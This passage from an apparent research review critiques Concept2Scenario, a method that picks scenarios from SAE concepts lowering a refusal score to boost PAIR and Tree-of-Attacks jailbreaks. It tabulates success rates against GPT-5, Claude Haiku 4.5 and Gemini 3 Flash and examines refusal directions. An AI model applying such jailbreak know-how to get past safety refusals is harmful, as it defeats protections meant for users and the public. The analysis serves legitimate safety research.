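| Target and attack | Original success | Invented by Gemini | From Qwen | From Llama | From Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
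| GPT-5, PAIR | 21.5% | −6.5 | −11.5 | −6.0 | +27.5 |
| GPT-5, Tree of Attacks | 14.0% | −8.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PAIR | 75.5% | −7.5 | +6.5 | +13.5 | +6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Tree of Attacks | 62.5% | −27.0 | +11.5 | +21.5 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, PAIR | 74.5% | −8.5 | +4.0 | +9.0 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Tree of Attacks | 64.0% | −10.0 | +5.5 | +8.5 | −7.5 |

The chosen scenarios raised success in 13 of the 18 comparisons, while the invented ones lowered it in all six. This is better evidence for the method than the results on open models, where the invented scenarios often did nearly as well as the chosen ones.

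On GPT-5, though, only the scenarios from one open model, Ministral, helped, and an attacker would not have known that in advance. The average change across the three libraries was 3.3 points for PAIR and 2.2 for Tree of Attacks. An attacker could try all three and keep the best, but that would again mean choosing scenarios by attack outcome.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the scenarios transfer because different model families share weaknesses. The families may share weaknesses in behaviour, but the researchers could not read the closed models' activations. A scenario that lowers the refusal score in Ministral may work on GPT-5 by lowering a similar signal, or in some other way.

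### Would another SAE find the same concepts?

The library also depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose, who reported the 30% overlap between SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the random training seed than an older type does. Peng and colleagues use TopK SAEs.

Concept2Scenario's results are more stable than that. When Peng and colleagues changed how they trained the SAE, between 32 and 38 of the top 50 concepts recurred. The studies may match features differently, but concepts selected by their effects could plausibly recur more often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for a model's predictions, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond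 to rare surface details of the text. Still, about a quarter to a third of Concept2Scenario's top 50 depends on how the SAE is trained.

Even a stable concept may weaken refusal for reasons unrelated to its name. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy, which raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. In the five larger models, the correlation between this effect and the overlap of the trait's direction with the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95. Removing the overlapping part shrank the effect. The effect therefore depended mainly on this overlap, which was hard to predict from the trait's meaning.

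Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their most harmful SAE features and a refusal direction, so this kind of geometry may not explain every case. But their features also had harmless descriptions, such as verbs that express possibility. In both studies, directions whose meanings had no obvious connection to safety weakened refusal. A concept that Gemini describes as a software fault may therefore lower the refusal score for a reason other than the model treating the request as a repair job.

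### How much of the success the refusal score explains

If scenarios succeed mainly because they lower the refusal score, scenarios built from concepts that don't lower it should add little. Peng and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with neutral concepts and with concepts that raise the score. The first and last rows of the table give the averages for the original attacks and for Gemini's invented scenarios.

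| Scenarios added to the attacks | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.7% |
| From concepts that raise the refusal score | 68.0% |
| From neutral concepts | 69.4% |
| From concepts that lower the refusal score | 72.6% |
| Invented by Gemini | 69.5% |

The results fall in the order the explanation predicts, but the differences are small. Scenarios from neutral concepts did as well as invented ones and accounted for 4.7 of the 7.9 points that the full method gained. Choosing concepts that lower the score added the other 3.2. Even scenarios from concepts that strengthen refusal did better than the original attacks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the attacker a varied list of specific scenarios, whatever their effect on the refusal signal.

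These figures could understate the role of the refusal score. An attacker model rewrites each scenario to fit the request, so the concept that led to the scenario's selection may be only weakly active in the final prompt. A scenario from a neutral concept may also activate other concepts that lower the score.

Across the two models, the size of the internal effect did not predict the size of the gain. The strongest single concept lowered the refusal score by about 2% in Qwen and 30% in Llama, yet the chosen scenarios beat the invented ones by similar averages, 4.3 points on Qwen and 4.7 on Llama. However, Llama had less room to improve, and the scores of two different probes may not be comparable.

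A single score may also miss part of what a jailbreak does. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes five directions that influence refusal in Llama 3 8B. PAIR and AutoDAN reduced the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%, while GCG reduced all five by 10% to 15%. A probe that mainly measured the first two would show a large effect from PAIR and a small one from GCG, even on requests where both attacks succeeded.

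D_i is also an average over many prompts. A concept might weaken refusal of some requests and strengthen it for others, leaving a mean effect near zero, and Concept2Scenario would then discard the concept. Kumar and Ahuja look for the changes that mattered in a particular jailbreak, which an average can't identify.

Peng and colleagues also do not test whether changing the model's tendency to refuse during a successful attack changes its answer, which leaves a gap in the evidence for their proposed path from prompt to answer. Their steering experiments change the concepts and measure the tendency to refuse, while their attacks change the prompt and measure the answer.

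Someone with the weights could run that test on the successful attacks by recording the refusal score for each final prompt, raising it to the score for the plain request, and generating the answer again. If most of the answers became refusals, while harmless requests in the same scenarios still got answers after an equally large edit, the drop in the score would explain most of the successes. If the model still gave many of the harmful answers, those attacks would have worked in some other way.
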